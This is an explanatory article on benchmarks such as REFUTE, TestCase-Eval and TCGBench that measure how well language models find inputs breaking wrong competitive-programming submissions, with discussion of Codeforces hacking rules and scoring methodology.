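# Finding inputs that break one specific wrong program: language models as hackers of code

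## What it takes to break one particular program

In competitive programming, people write short programs to solve precisely stated problems, and a computer judges each program by running it on test inputs. These tests can miss errors, so some contest sites also let contestants read a rival's program and submit an input they think will make it fail. Contestants call this a hack. Since early 2025, researchers have given language models the same task. The model receives a problem and one candidate program, the target program, and has to find an input that breaks it.

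### How a contest judges a program

A contest problem has a written statement that describes the task, the input format and the limits on input size. In one classic problem, the task is to find the largest sum of a non-empty run of neighbouring numbers. Suppose the input is a single line of 1 to 100,000 whole numbers, each between −1,000 and 1,000. For the line "3 −7 4 2" the answer is 6, from the run 4, 2. The statement also sets a time limit, say one second per test, and a memory limit.

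The site tests every submitted program on a fixed set of official tests and returns a verdict. "Accepted" means the program gave a correct output on every test within the limits. The other common verdicts are wrong answer, runtime error (the program crashed), time limit exceeded and memory limit exceeded. A program can therefore fail without printing a wrong number. One that adds up every run of consecutive numbers separately gets the right sum, but a line of 100,000 numbers contains about five billion runs, far too many to add up in one second.

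The usual fast method goes through the line once. It tracks the largest sum of a run that ends at the current number, and the best sum so far:

```
best = 0
current = 0
for x in numbers:
    current = max(x, current + x)
    best = max(best, current)
print(best)
```

This version has an error in its first line, which starts `best` at 0. On the input "-5" the only run is −5, so the correct answer is −5. The program sets `current` to −5, compares it with the 0 in `best`, and prints 0. If the input contains at least one number that is zero or more, the correct answer is at least 0 and the wrong starting value doesn't affect the output. The program therefore fails exactly when all the numbers are negative, and it would pass official tests that include no such input.

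### Hacking on Codeforces

Much of the research on this task takes its wrong programs from Codeforces, a large contest site. Its founder, MikeMirzayanov, set out the default rules in a blog post more than a decade ago. A round lasts two hours and has five problems, and the system randomly splits contestants into rooms of about 40. During the round it judges programs on a small number of tests, called pretests, and it runs the main tests afterwards. Contestants whose program has passed the pretests may lock that problem, which prevents them from submitting another program for it. In return, they may read the programs others in their room have submitted for that problem and try to break them. They may retype a rival's code to run it, but they may not copy it.

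The attacker either types in a test or submits an input generator, a short program that prints the test. An attack on the slow program above needs a generator, because nobody can type 100,000 numbers during a round. The system checks the test against the limits in the problem statement and ignores the attempt if the test violates them. Otherwise it runs the target program on the test. The attacker gains 100 points if the program fails and loses 50 if it passes, so an attempt gains points on average only when the chance of success is above one in three. After a successful hack, the victim loses the points for the problem, and the system adds the test to the pretests for their later submissions to that problem. A victim who had already locked the problem cannot submit again.

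In other formats, the attacks come after the contest. In the site's Educational Rounds, participants have 12 hours after the end to hack any program, and they may copy it and test it on their own machines (FelixArg (2026), in *Educational Codeforces Round 189 [Rated for Div. 2]*). Almost all contests also allow "uphacking", which MikeMirzayanov introduced in a later post: for a week after a round, participants from the stronger division may attack any program from it. A successful test is added to the problem's tests and applied to later submissions, but the hacked program keeps its contest verdict. The archive can therefore list a program as accepted even though somebody has already broken it, which matters to researchers who use contest verdicts as ground truth.

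The current Codeforces rules are hard to pin down. pilliamw (2026), in *Codeforces needs a Better Rules Page*, complained in March 2026 that they were scattered over five blog posts. According to an answer under the forum question *Can someone explain how hacking in codefores work?*, hacks earn points in rounds for the second division and in combined rounds, but not in the easier third and fourth divisions. Hacking during a round also seems to matter less than it did. Radewoosh, a contestant writing in May 2026, inferred from recent rounds that the final tests are now just the pretests plus any unexpected hacks, though the site has not announced this. If so, fewer wrong programs get past the pretests for a rival to find. For one round in April 2026 the organisers, wakanda-forever and wuhudsm (2026), in *Codeforces Round 1096 (Div. 2)*, switched hacks off for five of the seven problems. Hacks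 are also not certain to become final tests. djm03178 (2025), in *Hack tests not added for system testing*, reported a round in which six hacks were never added to the tests that decided the standings. Another site, the Universal Online Judge, also has a hack mechanism.

### What counts as a counterexample

The contest procedure translates directly into a definition. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, start from the falsification of scientific claims. A claim has the form "every input $x$ that meets the conditions $\mathcal{H}$ also has the property $\mathcal{P}$", and a counterexample is one input that meets $\mathcal{H}$ and lacks $\mathcal{P}$. For a program, $\mathcal{H}$ is the list of format rules and limits in the statement, and $\mathcal{P}$ is that the program solves the problem on that input. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, add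 an explicit condition on the program that supplies the right answer. Write $t$ for the target program and $r$ for the reference solution, a program that the judges trust to be correct. Let $V(x)=1$ if the input is legal, and let $C(x,p)=1$ if program $p$ finishes within the limits on $x$ and prints an acceptable output. Then $x$ is a counterexample to $t$ when

$$V(x)=1,\qquad C(x,r)=1,\qquad C(x,t)=0.$$

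For the program above, "-5" meets all three conditions: it is a legal line, a correct reference solution prints −5, and the target prints 0. If the problem statement had limited the numbers to between 0 and 1,000, the same line would be illegal and the program would be correct. A program is wrong only relative to its problem statement, so an attacker who misreads the limits produces useless inputs.

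The attacker supplies only the input $x$. Most unit tests also include the expected output, which a model writing the test can get wrong. In the setting of Shi and colleagues, the reference solution produces the output, which removes that source of error. The usual score is the hack success rate, the share of wrong target programs for which the model finds a valid counterexample.

Three pieces of software stand behind the three conditions. The validator decides whether an input obeys the statement. The reference solution establishes a right output. The checker decides whether a program's output is acceptable, and it has real work to do when a problem has several correct outputs. A fault in any of them produces a false result:

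| Part | Fault | False result |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | lets an illegal input through | a correct program can count as broken |
| Validator | rejects a legal input | a real counterexample goes to waste |
| Reference solution | is wrong where the target is right | a correct output counts as an error |
| Reference solution | makes the same mistake as the target | a real counterexample counts as a failed attempt |
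| Checker | accepts a wrong output | a real counterexample counts as a failed attempt |
| Checker | rejects a correct output | a correct program can count as broken |

In the largest-sum problem, even a small fault in the validator can give a wrong result. No legal sum exceeds 100 million, so a correct program may store its sums in 32-bit integers, which hold values up to about 2.1 billion. If a loose validator accepts the number 3,000,000,000, that program fails while a reference solution with wider integers does not, and the hack is recorded as successful even though the program is correct. A validator that wrongly requires at least two numbers rejects the valid input "-5". Validators are usually simple to write, but Shi and colleagues mention problem statements that guarantee a graph has a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every point exactly once, and checking that guarantee is itself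 a hard algorithmic problem.

A faulty reference solution is harder to notice, because the other parts take its output as the standard. If it starts its best value at 0, as the target does, both programs give the same output on "-5" and the hack fails. Commenters under MikeMirzayanov's uphacking post say that the live site also takes its expected output from the reference solution, and that if the system detects that this solution has failed, it reports a failure for people to sort out.

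A problem with more than one correct output needs a checker. Suppose the problem asked for the run itself as well as its sum. On "3 −3 3", the first number, the last number and the whole line each sum to 3, so a checker that compares the output with the reference solution's text would reject two of the three right answers. In the Codeforces guide to writing checkers, Zlobober gives a subtler example, where contestants must find the heaviest path between two points. The bad checker assumes that the jury's path is the best one and marks any other weight as wrong, even a heavier one. The better checker examines both paths with the same code and, if the contestant's path beats the jury's, returns a special "Fail" verdict, which calls for an investigation. Sinha and colleagues leave out problems with several correct outputs, so a plain comparison with the reference solution is enough.

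### Guessing against reading

None of this explains why an attacker should read the target program at all. Random inputs are cheap, and a computer can try thousands of them. Against the largest-sum program, though, they do badly. Take lines of ten non-zero numbers, each positive or negative with equal chance. All ten are negative with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10}=\tfrac{1}{1024},$$

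and a hundred independent lines include at least one such case with probability

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{100}\approx 0.093,$$

or about 9%. An even chance of catching the error takes some 710 lines. With twenty numbers per line the odds for a single test fall to about one in a million, so making the tests bigger, which helps against slow programs, makes this error harder to find.

Someone who reads the code sees `best = 0`, asks when the right answer could be below 0, and types "-5".

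The example slightly overstates the advantage of reading the program. A random line with only one number catches the error half the time, and an experienced test author would routinely include very short lines and all-negative lines. But that author has to anticipate this mistake, and every other one that anyone might make, from the problem statement alone. Test-suite generation means producing a set of inputs meant to catch any wrong program, while targeted generation means reading one program and producing an input meant to break it. The benchmarks TestCase-Eval and TCGBench compare the two.

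Sinha and colleagues also tried random inputs on real contest programs. They gave a language model the problem statement without the wrong program, had it write a random input generator, and ran the generator for up to a minute. This broke 58 of 403 wrong programs, or 14%. The share is probably higher among ordinary wrong submissions, because the researchers had favoured programs with subtle errors, such as those that had passed many tests before failing.

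### Proof in one direction only

If the validator, reference solution and checker all worked correctly, a single counterexample, such as the "-5" that produced a 0, proves the program wrong no matter how many other tests it passes. Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove the program correct. The wrong program above passes a hundred random lines of ten numbers 91% of the time, so someone who started with even odds between "correct" and "has this error" should still put the chance of the error at about 48% after a hundred passed tests.

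Testing also cannot cover every input, since there are about 10<sup>33</sup> possible lines of even just ten integers between −1,000 and 1,000. More generally, by Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A mathematical argument about the code can still prove a particular program correct, and this is not difficult for a six-line program, but it is different from looking for a counterexample and giving up.

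This asymmetry matters for how developers train language models to write code. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a reward, and training makes the high-reward attempts more likely. For code, the reward is commonly 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, so passing the tests stands in for being correct. According to *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026), such a reward is reliable only if the tests are complete and their expected outputs are trustworthy. When the tests are incomplete, a wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) call this a false positive and warn that it reinforces the wrong behaviour; a false negative, where a correct program fails a faulty test, penalises correct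 behaviour. If the tests included an input that breaks the wrong program, that program would no longer get the reward.

It is less clear how much damage such rewards do. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained the same small model twice on 250 simple Python tasks, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with a separate set of about a hundred per task. The original tests accept the same wrong program every time it appears, so the error does not average out as random noise would. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that were rewarded in training with the original tests but failed the larger set, and confirmed real bugs in about 48% of them. Yet the two versions of the model ended 0.2 percentage points apart on new tasks, within the margin Zhang had set in advance as negligible. The wrong outputs already appeared in samples from the models before training,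 which suggests that the weak tests rewarded existing mistakes without introducing new ones. By contrast, *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports that on competition-level problems, tests that are better at detecting subtle bugs can greatly improve a model's performance after reinforcement learning. Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps on short tasks, so the small gap is weak evidence about large models on hard problems, where an error can go undetected in many more places.

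## REFUTE: counterexamples to wrong Codeforces submissions

In February 2025 Sinha and colleagues published REFUTE (Refuting Erroneous Findings Using Targeted Examples), a benchmark in which a model must find counterexamples to 324 wrong programs that people had submitted to Codeforces. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke about 9% of the programs. Judging by its contest rating, it should have solved 48.7% of the same problems from scratch. The researchers concluded that finding a counterexample can be harder than solving the problem, though this conclusion depends a good deal on how they chose the 324 programs.

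### From 647 problems to 324 wrong programs

The researchers started with 647 problems from recent contests. Recent problems are less likely to appear in a model's training data. Codeforces also doesn't show long tests in full, so a model usually can't look up the input that broke a given program. Excluding unsuitable problems, such as those with several correct outputs, cut the list to 495 and then to 403.

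A popular contest problem attracts thousands of wrong submissions, and many of them fail on one of the first tests because of a crude mistake. Sinha and colleagues wanted subtle errors, so they ranked the submissions with a formula based on whether somebody hacked the program after the contest, how many tests it passed, and whether its author was an expert. A program that someone hacked after the contest had already passed the official tests. One that first fails on test 60 usually has a narrower error than one that fails on test 2. Experts also make fewer obvious mistakes.

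Even with this ranking, the standard tests expose errors in most of the programs in REFUTE. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted only 42 programs whose errors those tests had missed.

The researchers then ran the blind random search described earlier and removed the 58 programs it broke, because an attacker could break those without understanding them. That left 345 programs.

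They also removed 21 submissions with errors that their authors had planted for others to hack, such as a line added to a correct program to print the wrong answer for one particular number. A model could spot such a line without understanding the algorithm, so it could score on these programs without the ability that REFUTE is meant to measure.

The remaining 324 programs cover 34 topics in algorithms. Codeforces rates problems and contestants on the same scale. The problems are rated from 1200, which is fairly easy, to 3500, which very few people can solve, and the contestants who wrote the wrong programs are rated from about 700 to 3800. According to the workshop poster by Sinha, Goel and colleagues, every step of the selection can run automatically, and a Codeforces Grandmaster, one of the site's top-rated contestants, checked the quality. REFUTE includes only programs that produce wrong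 outputs, so it leaves out those that are merely too slow.

### Why the model writes a program

The model doesn't answer with the input itself. It writes an input generator, which the benchmark then runs.

One reason is length. Suppose someone has repaired the `best = 0` error in the largest-sum program but stores the sums as single-precision floating-point numbers. This format holds every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly. Just above that it holds only even numbers, so it rounds odd sums. Each number in the input is at most 1,000, which means that no line with fewer than 16,778 numbers can trigger the error. A model would have to write out tens of thousands of digits without a slip. As a generator, the counterexample is one line of Python:

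```
print(*[999] * 20000)
```

The correct answer on this input is 19,980,000. For most of the last 3,200 numbers, the program with the rounding error adds 1,000 instead of 999, so it ends at 19,983,204.

A random search would also fail to break this program. In a random line of 100,000 numbers, positive and negative values largely cancel out, and the largest sum is typically a few hundred thousand, far below the 16.8 million needed to trigger the error. Someone who reads the code and knows the number format can break it at once. REFUTE's filters favour wrong programs of this sort.

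A generator can also build a graph with a particular structure, or try thousands of small inputs and print the first counterexample it finds. Running time is therefore the format's only limit on how the model searches.

### What the models scored

Sinha and colleagues tested the models under several conditions. In the zero-shot condition the model received only the task, and in the few-shot condition it also saw worked examples. In the agent condition it could write code, run it, look at the result and try again, either with or without a demonstration. In another condition the prompt included a correct solution to the problem. Sinha and colleagues wanted to imitate a future model that can solve nearly every problem, and to see whether that ability would be enough to break wrong programs too.

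The researchers noticed that the models rarely searched for a counterexample by trying many inputs, as human contestants often do. They therefore added a condition that explicitly told the model to write a random search. The idea, which contestants call stress testing, is simple:

```
while time remains:
    x = small random input
    if target(x) != brute_force(x):
        print(x)
        stop
```

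Here `brute_force` is a second solution to the problem, too slow for the contest but simple enough that it should be right. The model also had to write this solution. In the final condition, the search used the correct solution instead of `brute_force`. The paper gives the search time limit as two minutes in the main text and one minute in the appendix.

The poster condenses the results into one number for prompting and one for the agent. It also adds Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released the same month the paper came out. The last column shows the estimated solve rate and the others show hack success rates, all as percentages.

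| Model | Prompt | Agent | Prompt with correct solution | Search with own brute force | Search with correct solution | Estimated solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 9.3 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 8.3 | – | 48.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 3.4 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 9.9 | 44.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 | – | – | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 15.1 | 10.8 |
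| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 7.7 | – |

The poster has dollar signs where search results are missing, presumably because the runs would have cost too much. The paper's figure for o3-mini with prompting is 8.9%, and the poster's is 9.3%.

These percentages correspond to very few programs. The 9.3% for o3-mini is about 30 of 324, and its 8.6% as an agent is 28. With a sample this size, the standard error on a score of 9% is about 1.6 percentage points, so many of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

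Some larger patterns are probably real. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model to reason at length before answering, and R1 did about twice as well as V3, both with prompting and as an agent. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also reasons before it answers, but it had the lowest score with prompting. Being able to run code raised R1's score from 5.8% to 8.6% but hardly changed the others' scores. This is surprising, because a human contestant would expect to gain a lot from running the wrong program on test inputs.

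### Where the attempts went wrong

Showing the models a correct solution hardly helped. DeepSeek V3 broke three more programs and Gemini one more, while o3-mini did no better. The other three models did worse, including Claude 3.7, whose score fell from 8.0% to 3.4%. The models therefore failed at least partly for reasons other than not knowing how to solve the problem.

Seeing a correct solution helped the models much more when they were told to use it in a search. DeepSeek V3 broke 3.7% of the programs when the prompt only included the solution, and 15.1% when the prompt also told it to search for an input on which the solution and the wrong program give different outputs. It could have written such a search without being told to, since a generator may contain any code, but it mostly didn't. R1 went from 4.6% to 9.9%, and Gemini from 2.5% to 7.7%.

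Without a trusted solution, the search depends on the model's own brute-force program, which was often wrong. If that program contains the same mistake as the target program, the two agree on every input and the search finds nothing. If it contains a different mistake, the search can stop at an input that the target handles correctly. Suppose the brute-force program for the largest-sum problem skips runs of a single number. On the line "5 -1" it computes 4, while the target program correctly prints 5. Because the outputs differ, the search submits "5 -1" as a counterexample, and the attempt fails. Random search tends to hit a mistake of this kind within the first few inputs, long before it reaches an input that would expose the target's rarer error.

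The table gives an idea of how much this lowered the scores. Replacing the brute-force program with a correct solution raised the number of programs V3 broke from 13 to 49, R1 from 13 to 32, and Gemini from 12 to 25. Oddly, V3 beat R1 here after doing worse in the two ordinary conditions. Perhaps V3 stuck more closely to the instruction to search, while R1 tried to work out a clever input, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

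Even with a correct solution to compare against, the best search missed 85% of the programs, partly because the earlier filter had already removed those that random inputs break most easily. The remaining errors show up only on inputs with a special structure or size, which a generator has to be designed to produce. Search still broke about 6% of the programs that the models had not broken by other means, although it lowered the overall scores of R1 and o3-mini.

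The other common failure was an invalid input. A problem statement may require a connected graph, distinct numbers, or a total size below some limit for all the cases in one file, and a generator that doesn't enforce one of these conditions produces an input that doesn't count. According to the poster, long prompts did not cause the low scores.

Neither the difficulty of the problem nor the skill of the program's author predicted whether a model would succeed. Models are more likely to understand easy problems, so one would expect those to be easier to attack, but each score rests on at most a few dozen successes, too few to reveal a modest trend. The selection of programs may also have offset this advantage. Easy problems attract many more submissions, so the top-ranked wrong program comes from a larger pool and may contain a subtler error. On programs that somebody had hacked, the success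 rate was 4%, plus or minus 1 point. This is within the range of the models' overall scores, so these programs were not clearly harder either.

### The estimated solve rate

Sinha and colleagues did not have o3-mini solve the 324 problems. They calculated the 48.7% from the Codeforces rating that OpenAI had reported for it. Ratings of this kind go back to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result of a game. Codeforces treats a problem as an opponent: a contestant whose rating equals the problem's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. For a model with rating $r$ and a problem of difficulty $d$, the standard formula is

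$$P(\text{solve})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(d-r)/400}}.$$

If a problem is rated 400 points above the model, the model's chance of solving it is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Averaging these chances over all the problems gives the estimated solve rate.

The paper's formula has 4000 in place of 400, which is almost certainly a misprint because it makes the published estimates impossible. With 4000, a model would still have a 44% chance of solving a problem 400 points above its rating. Claude 3.5 has an estimated solve rate of 6.6%, so its chance of solving the hardest problem can be at most 6.6%. For the chance to be that low with 4000 in the formula, the problem would have to be at least 4600 points above the model's rating. The hardest problems in REFUTE have a difficulty of 3500, so Claude 3.5's rating would have to be below −1100, and no model had a rating anywhere near that.

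With the right constant, the estimate is reasonable but rough. The rating comes from other problems, and the formula describes how people's results vary with difficulty. A model with the same rating as a person may be much better on some topics and worse on others. Contestants can also resubmit after a rejection, so their ratings partly reflect repeated attempts, while a model in the prompt condition gives one answer. Still, the estimate would have to be about five times too high to explain the difference between it and 9.3%, which is unlikely.

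### Is it harder to break a program than to solve the problem?

The poster's answer to whether solutions to algorithmic problems are easier to check than to find is "NO!". People usually expect checking to be easier, as with a sudoku that may take an hour to fill in but only a minute to check.

The sudoku comparison is misleading because a program has to be correct on every legal input, and no quick procedure checks them all. A counterexample is easy to check by running the wrong program and a correct one on it and comparing their outputs. Finding one requires searching an enormous set of inputs, and someone who knows the correct solution still may not know which inputs the wrong program fails on. So it isn't strange, in principle, for a model to solve a problem but fail to break a wrong solution to it.

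The choice of programs makes it hard to tell whether this is typical. The solve rate is an average over problems, while the hack success rate is an average over programs that the researchers picked because they were hard to break. Suppose each problem had twenty wrong submissions and a model could break sixteen of them. Most people would say the model is good at finding counterexamples, but it would score 0% on a benchmark that used only the most robust submission for each problem.

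The last two filters removed 79 of the 403 programs. If o3-mini had broken all 79 in addition to its 30, it would have scored 109 out of 403, or 27%, still well below 48.7%. So removing easy random targets and planted bait doesn't explain the gap. We can't put a similar limit on the effect of the ranking, because Sinha and colleagues didn't test the models on lower-ranked submissions. A fair comparison would draw wrong submissions at random and have the model solve the same problems. On such a sample o3-mini would surely have broken a larger share of the programs, and that share might have matched its solve rate.

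The results with a correct solution in the prompt are better evidence for the researchers' view, because they don't rely on the rating. None of the models given the solution broke more than 9.3% of the programs. This shows that there are many wrong programs a model can't break even when it knows the answer to the problem, but not that most wrong programs are like that. The search results weaken the finding somewhat. A plain instruction to compare the two programs on random inputs raised V3's success fourfold, so part of what looked like an inability to falsify was a poor choice of method.

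People had found counterexamples to all these programs, but that is also weak evidence of how well they would do at the model's task. The official tests exposed the error in most of the programs, and problem setters write most of those tests before anyone has submitted a program. A suite of dozens of tests has dozens of chances to catch a mistake its author never saw. The model instead has to read the program and submit one input, and its 9% is little guide to how a human expert would do under the same conditions.

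Later work supports a weaker version of the claim. *VIBEPASS* (2026) tested twelve models on a different set of faulty programs. When told that a program contained a bug, the models wrote a legal input 86.4% of the time on average, but only 61.3% of their tests both exposed the bug and gave the right output. Finding an input that exposed the bug was harder than predicting the output, which models got right about 96% of the time once they had found such an input. Salesforce's summary of *VIBEPASS* contrasts these results with the scores above 90% that such models routinely reach on standard code-writing benchmarks. Those benchmarks use different problems, so the comparison has a similar weakness to REFUTE's, but the gap is in the same direction and much smaller than the one REFUTE found.

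### Scores from early 2025

REFUTE was meant to be a live benchmark, with problems added from new contests, and the poster announced a version on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that also adds recent problems. Yet there seem to be no published REFUTE results for any model after Claude 3.7, and researchers still refer to the original figures. In October 2026, *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, a paper on counterexamples in mathematics, cited REFUTE for the sharp asymmetry it found between solving problems and falsifying incorrect solutions.

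BGPT has an unrelated benchmark that is also called REFUTE, with a pilot of 24 items drawn from 10 papers. It includes scores for 2026 models, but they can't replace the missing results.

The 9% therefore comes from models that are now almost two years old. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured an overall hack success rate of 75.69% for Claude Opus 4.8 on other collections of wrong programs. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from easier programs until someone runs a current model on the original 324.

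## TestCase-Eval and TCGBench: whole test suites compared with targeted inputs

In REFUTE every model saw the program it had to break, so the scores can't show how much reading the program helped. Two benchmarks from June 2025, TestCase-Eval and TCGBench, test the same models both on writing tests from the problem statement alone and on writing an input to break one particular program. Surprisingly, most models in TestCase-Eval broke a larger share of the wrong programs when they had not seen the code.

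### Two tasks on the same wrong programs

*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TestCase-Eval, which uses 500 problems from the 2024 Codeforces contests. Each problem has one correct output per input and at least 1,000 wrong submissions. The researchers collected 200 of these submissions per problem, in C++, Python and Java, for a total of 100,000 wrong programs. All of them compile and pass the basic tests.

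In the first task the model sees only the problem statement and writes $N$ inputs. Let $F$ be the set of wrong programs and $F(t)$ the programs that input $t$ breaks. The score is the share of wrong programs that at least one of the inputs breaks:

$$\text{Cov@}N=\frac{\left|F(t_1)\cup F(t_2)\cup\dots\cup F(t_N)\right|}{|F|}$$

Suppose there are ten wrong programs, the first input breaks programs 1 to 5, and the second breaks programs 4 to 7. Then Cov@1 is 50% and Cov@2 is 70%, because programs 4 and 5 count only once.

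The second task imitates hacking on Codeforces. The model sees the statement and one target program, and it has a single input with which to break it. Yang and colleagues drew 20 targets per problem, 10,000 in all. If $S$ is the set of targets, $t_f$ is the input written for target $f$, and $e(f,t_f)$ is 1 when that input breaks $f$ and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f\in S}e(f,t_f).$$

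The paper's name for this is the fault exposure rate. It is the hack success rate with one attempt.

The prompts for the two tasks are almost identical apart from the target program. Both require a small input and forbid the model to write code that generates it, whereas Sinha and colleagues required such code in REFUTE. A model therefore can't use an input like the 20,000 copies of 999 that exposed the rounding error in the largest-sum program. A small input can still test many things at once, because in 439 of the 500 problems one input contains several separate cases, and a program fails if it gets any of them wrong.

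### Models and experts on both tasks

Yang and colleagues tested 19 models. Two human experts, with Codeforces ratings of 2080 and 2237, did both tasks for 20 of the problems. The table shows scores, in percent, for some of the models and the average for the experts. The last three columns split the targeted score by the difficulty of the target program, which depends on how early it first failed in the official tests. The earliest 40% to fail count as easy, the next 30% as medium and the latest 30% as hard.

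| | One untargeted input | Twenty untargeted inputs | One targeted input | Easy targets | Medium targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2 | 97.2 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8 | 95.7 | 43.8 | 52.7 | 42.5 | 33.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.9 | 82.6 | 41.6 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 92.1 | 41.3 | 48.6 | 39.8 | 33.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 37.3 | 78.3 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 38.0 | 30.2 |
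| GPT-4.1 | 45.3 | 80.0 | 36.5 | 42.9 | 34.3 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.8 | 90.9 | 34.3 | 37.9 | 33.5 | 30.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 30.4 | 65.3 | 33.8 | 35.7 | 31.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.2 | 73.1 | 29.0 | 33.6 | 27.5 | 24.2 |

The top four models on the targeted task all reason at length before answering. Reasoning also helped in a smaller way, as models broke more targets when prompted to think step by step than when prompted to print only the input.

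Success rates varied widely with the type of error. Qwen3-32B broke 52.2% of the targets that print a wrong output, 38.7% of those that crash, and just over a fifth of those that exceed the time or memory limit. Short inputs can overload a program only in some problems, such as when the program counts up to a number in the input. It is harder to see why Mistral-Small-24B, a weaker model overall, broke 40.0% of the targets with memory errors when Qwen3-32B broke 22.3%.

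Models also did better on Python programs than on C++ or Java. Yang and colleagues suggest that Python's flexible typing makes it easier to generate inputs that reveal errors. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the input is plain text whatever language the program is written in. Perhaps people who submit in Python make different mistakes.

### Why reading the program didn't help

Cov@1 is the chance that one untargeted input breaks a wrong program. A model that ignored the code in the second task would be writing another untargeted input, so it should break about the same share of its targets. Qwen3-32B broke only 43.8% of its targets, compared with a Cov@1 of 50.8%, and 15 of the other 18 models also did worse on the second task. On average, the 19 models broke 38.7% of the wrong programs without seeing the code and 34.5% of their targets after seeing it.

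The experts went from 56.2% to 93.3%. For them one targeted input was worth as much as ten untargeted ones, which broke 93.5%.

The results by difficulty level also suggest that the models made little use of the code. Untargeted inputs work best against programs that fail early, and Qwen3-32B's success followed that pattern, falling by almost 20 points from easy targets to hard ones. Someone who has found the mistake can build an input for it even if the mistake is rare, and the experts' success fell by only about 3 points.

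Some models did use the code. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1, gained almost 10 points from seeing the target program. QwQ-32B and Gemma-3-12B gained about 3 points each.

Nor does a drop mean that a model ignored what it saw. A model that believes it has found the mistake may write a narrow input for that mistake alone, and lose the variety that made its untargeted input effective. Suppose it identifies the mistake correctly with probability $q$ and then always succeeds, while a narrow input for the wrong mistake still works 20% of the time. Its hack success rate is

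$$q+0.2\,(1-q).$$

This equals 43.8% when $q$ is about 0.30. On these made-up numbers, a model that correctly diagnoses three programs in ten would still do better with a broad input that works half the time. It could also combine the two approaches, since most of the problems accept many cases in one input. If it adds the case it thinks will break the target to a varied set, it loses nothing when the diagnosis is wrong. Judging by their scores, the models mostly didn't do this.

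The wrong program may also mislead the model. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that on real-world code, tests that models wrote from incorrect code were 47% worse at detecting bugs than tests written from correct code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), 3.84% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code confirmed the bug, passing on the buggy version and failing on the repaired one, while only 2.98% exposed it. Those tests include an expected output, which a model can get wrong by copying what the code does. That can't happen in TestCase-Eval, but a model that accepts the program's logic as correct will also have trouble finding an input that breaks it.

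### How far to trust the comparison

Yang and colleagues chose the targets from the wrong programs to match the full set in difficulty and type of error. The overall scores are consistent with this, since each is the average of the easy, medium and hard scores with weights of 40, 30 and 30%. Some difference in the mix probably remains, and a harder mix would lower the targeted scores, but the difference would have to be large to explain Llama-3.1-70B's fall from 47.8% to 34.3%. Chance doesn't explain the fall well either, because each Cov@1 score is based on one input for each of 500 problems, which gives a standard error of at most 2.2 points.

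The human figures are much less certain. With 20 problems, the standard error of the experts' Cov@1 could be as high as 11 points. A 37-point improvement is too large to be due to chance, but other experts or other problems could easily have given 80% instead of 93%. Yang and colleagues also don't say whether the experts could run the programs or had to keep to small inputs, so the experts and the models may not have worked under the same conditions.

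A larger worry is that some of the successes against slow programs may have come from illegal inputs. The overall scores and the scores by type of error imply that about a quarter of the targets exceeded the time or memory limit. If the full set has the same mix, Qwen3-32B's twenty small inputs could reach 95.7% only by breaking more than four fifths of those programs. Some of them may also print wrong outputs or get stuck on small legal inputs. But a short illegal input can break them too, for example by giving a list length far above the limit in the problem statement, and the paper describes no validator, so we can't tell how many successes came from such inputs. The problem would affect both tasks, so it makes the individual scores less reliable but doesn't obviously explain the gap between them.

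All 19 models date from the spring of 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may make better use of the code.

### TCGBench: problems the models could solve

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Reliable Test Case Generators?*, built TCGBench from 208 problems on Luogu, a Chinese site that judges programs. Of these, 129 come from NOIP, a national contest for young people in China, and 79 are standard exercises such as implementing a well-known algorithm. The researchers kept only problems that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved completely at the first attempt. This removes much of the doubt that hangs over REFUTE, where a model might fail to break a program because it couldn't solve the problem. (A second dataset called TCGBench, from *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), has 1,840 problems and is unrelated.)

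In TCGBench, unlike in TestCase-Eval, the model writes an input generator in Python. In the first task, it sees only the problem statement and has to write a valid generator. Cao and colleagues ran each generator ten times and gave every input to at least five correct programs. The generator counts as valid if the correct programs always produce the same output and none of them crashes or takes longer than ten seconds. The generator also has to set sizes, such as the length of a list, to the largest value the statement allows. Otherwise, a model could pass by producing tiny inputs.

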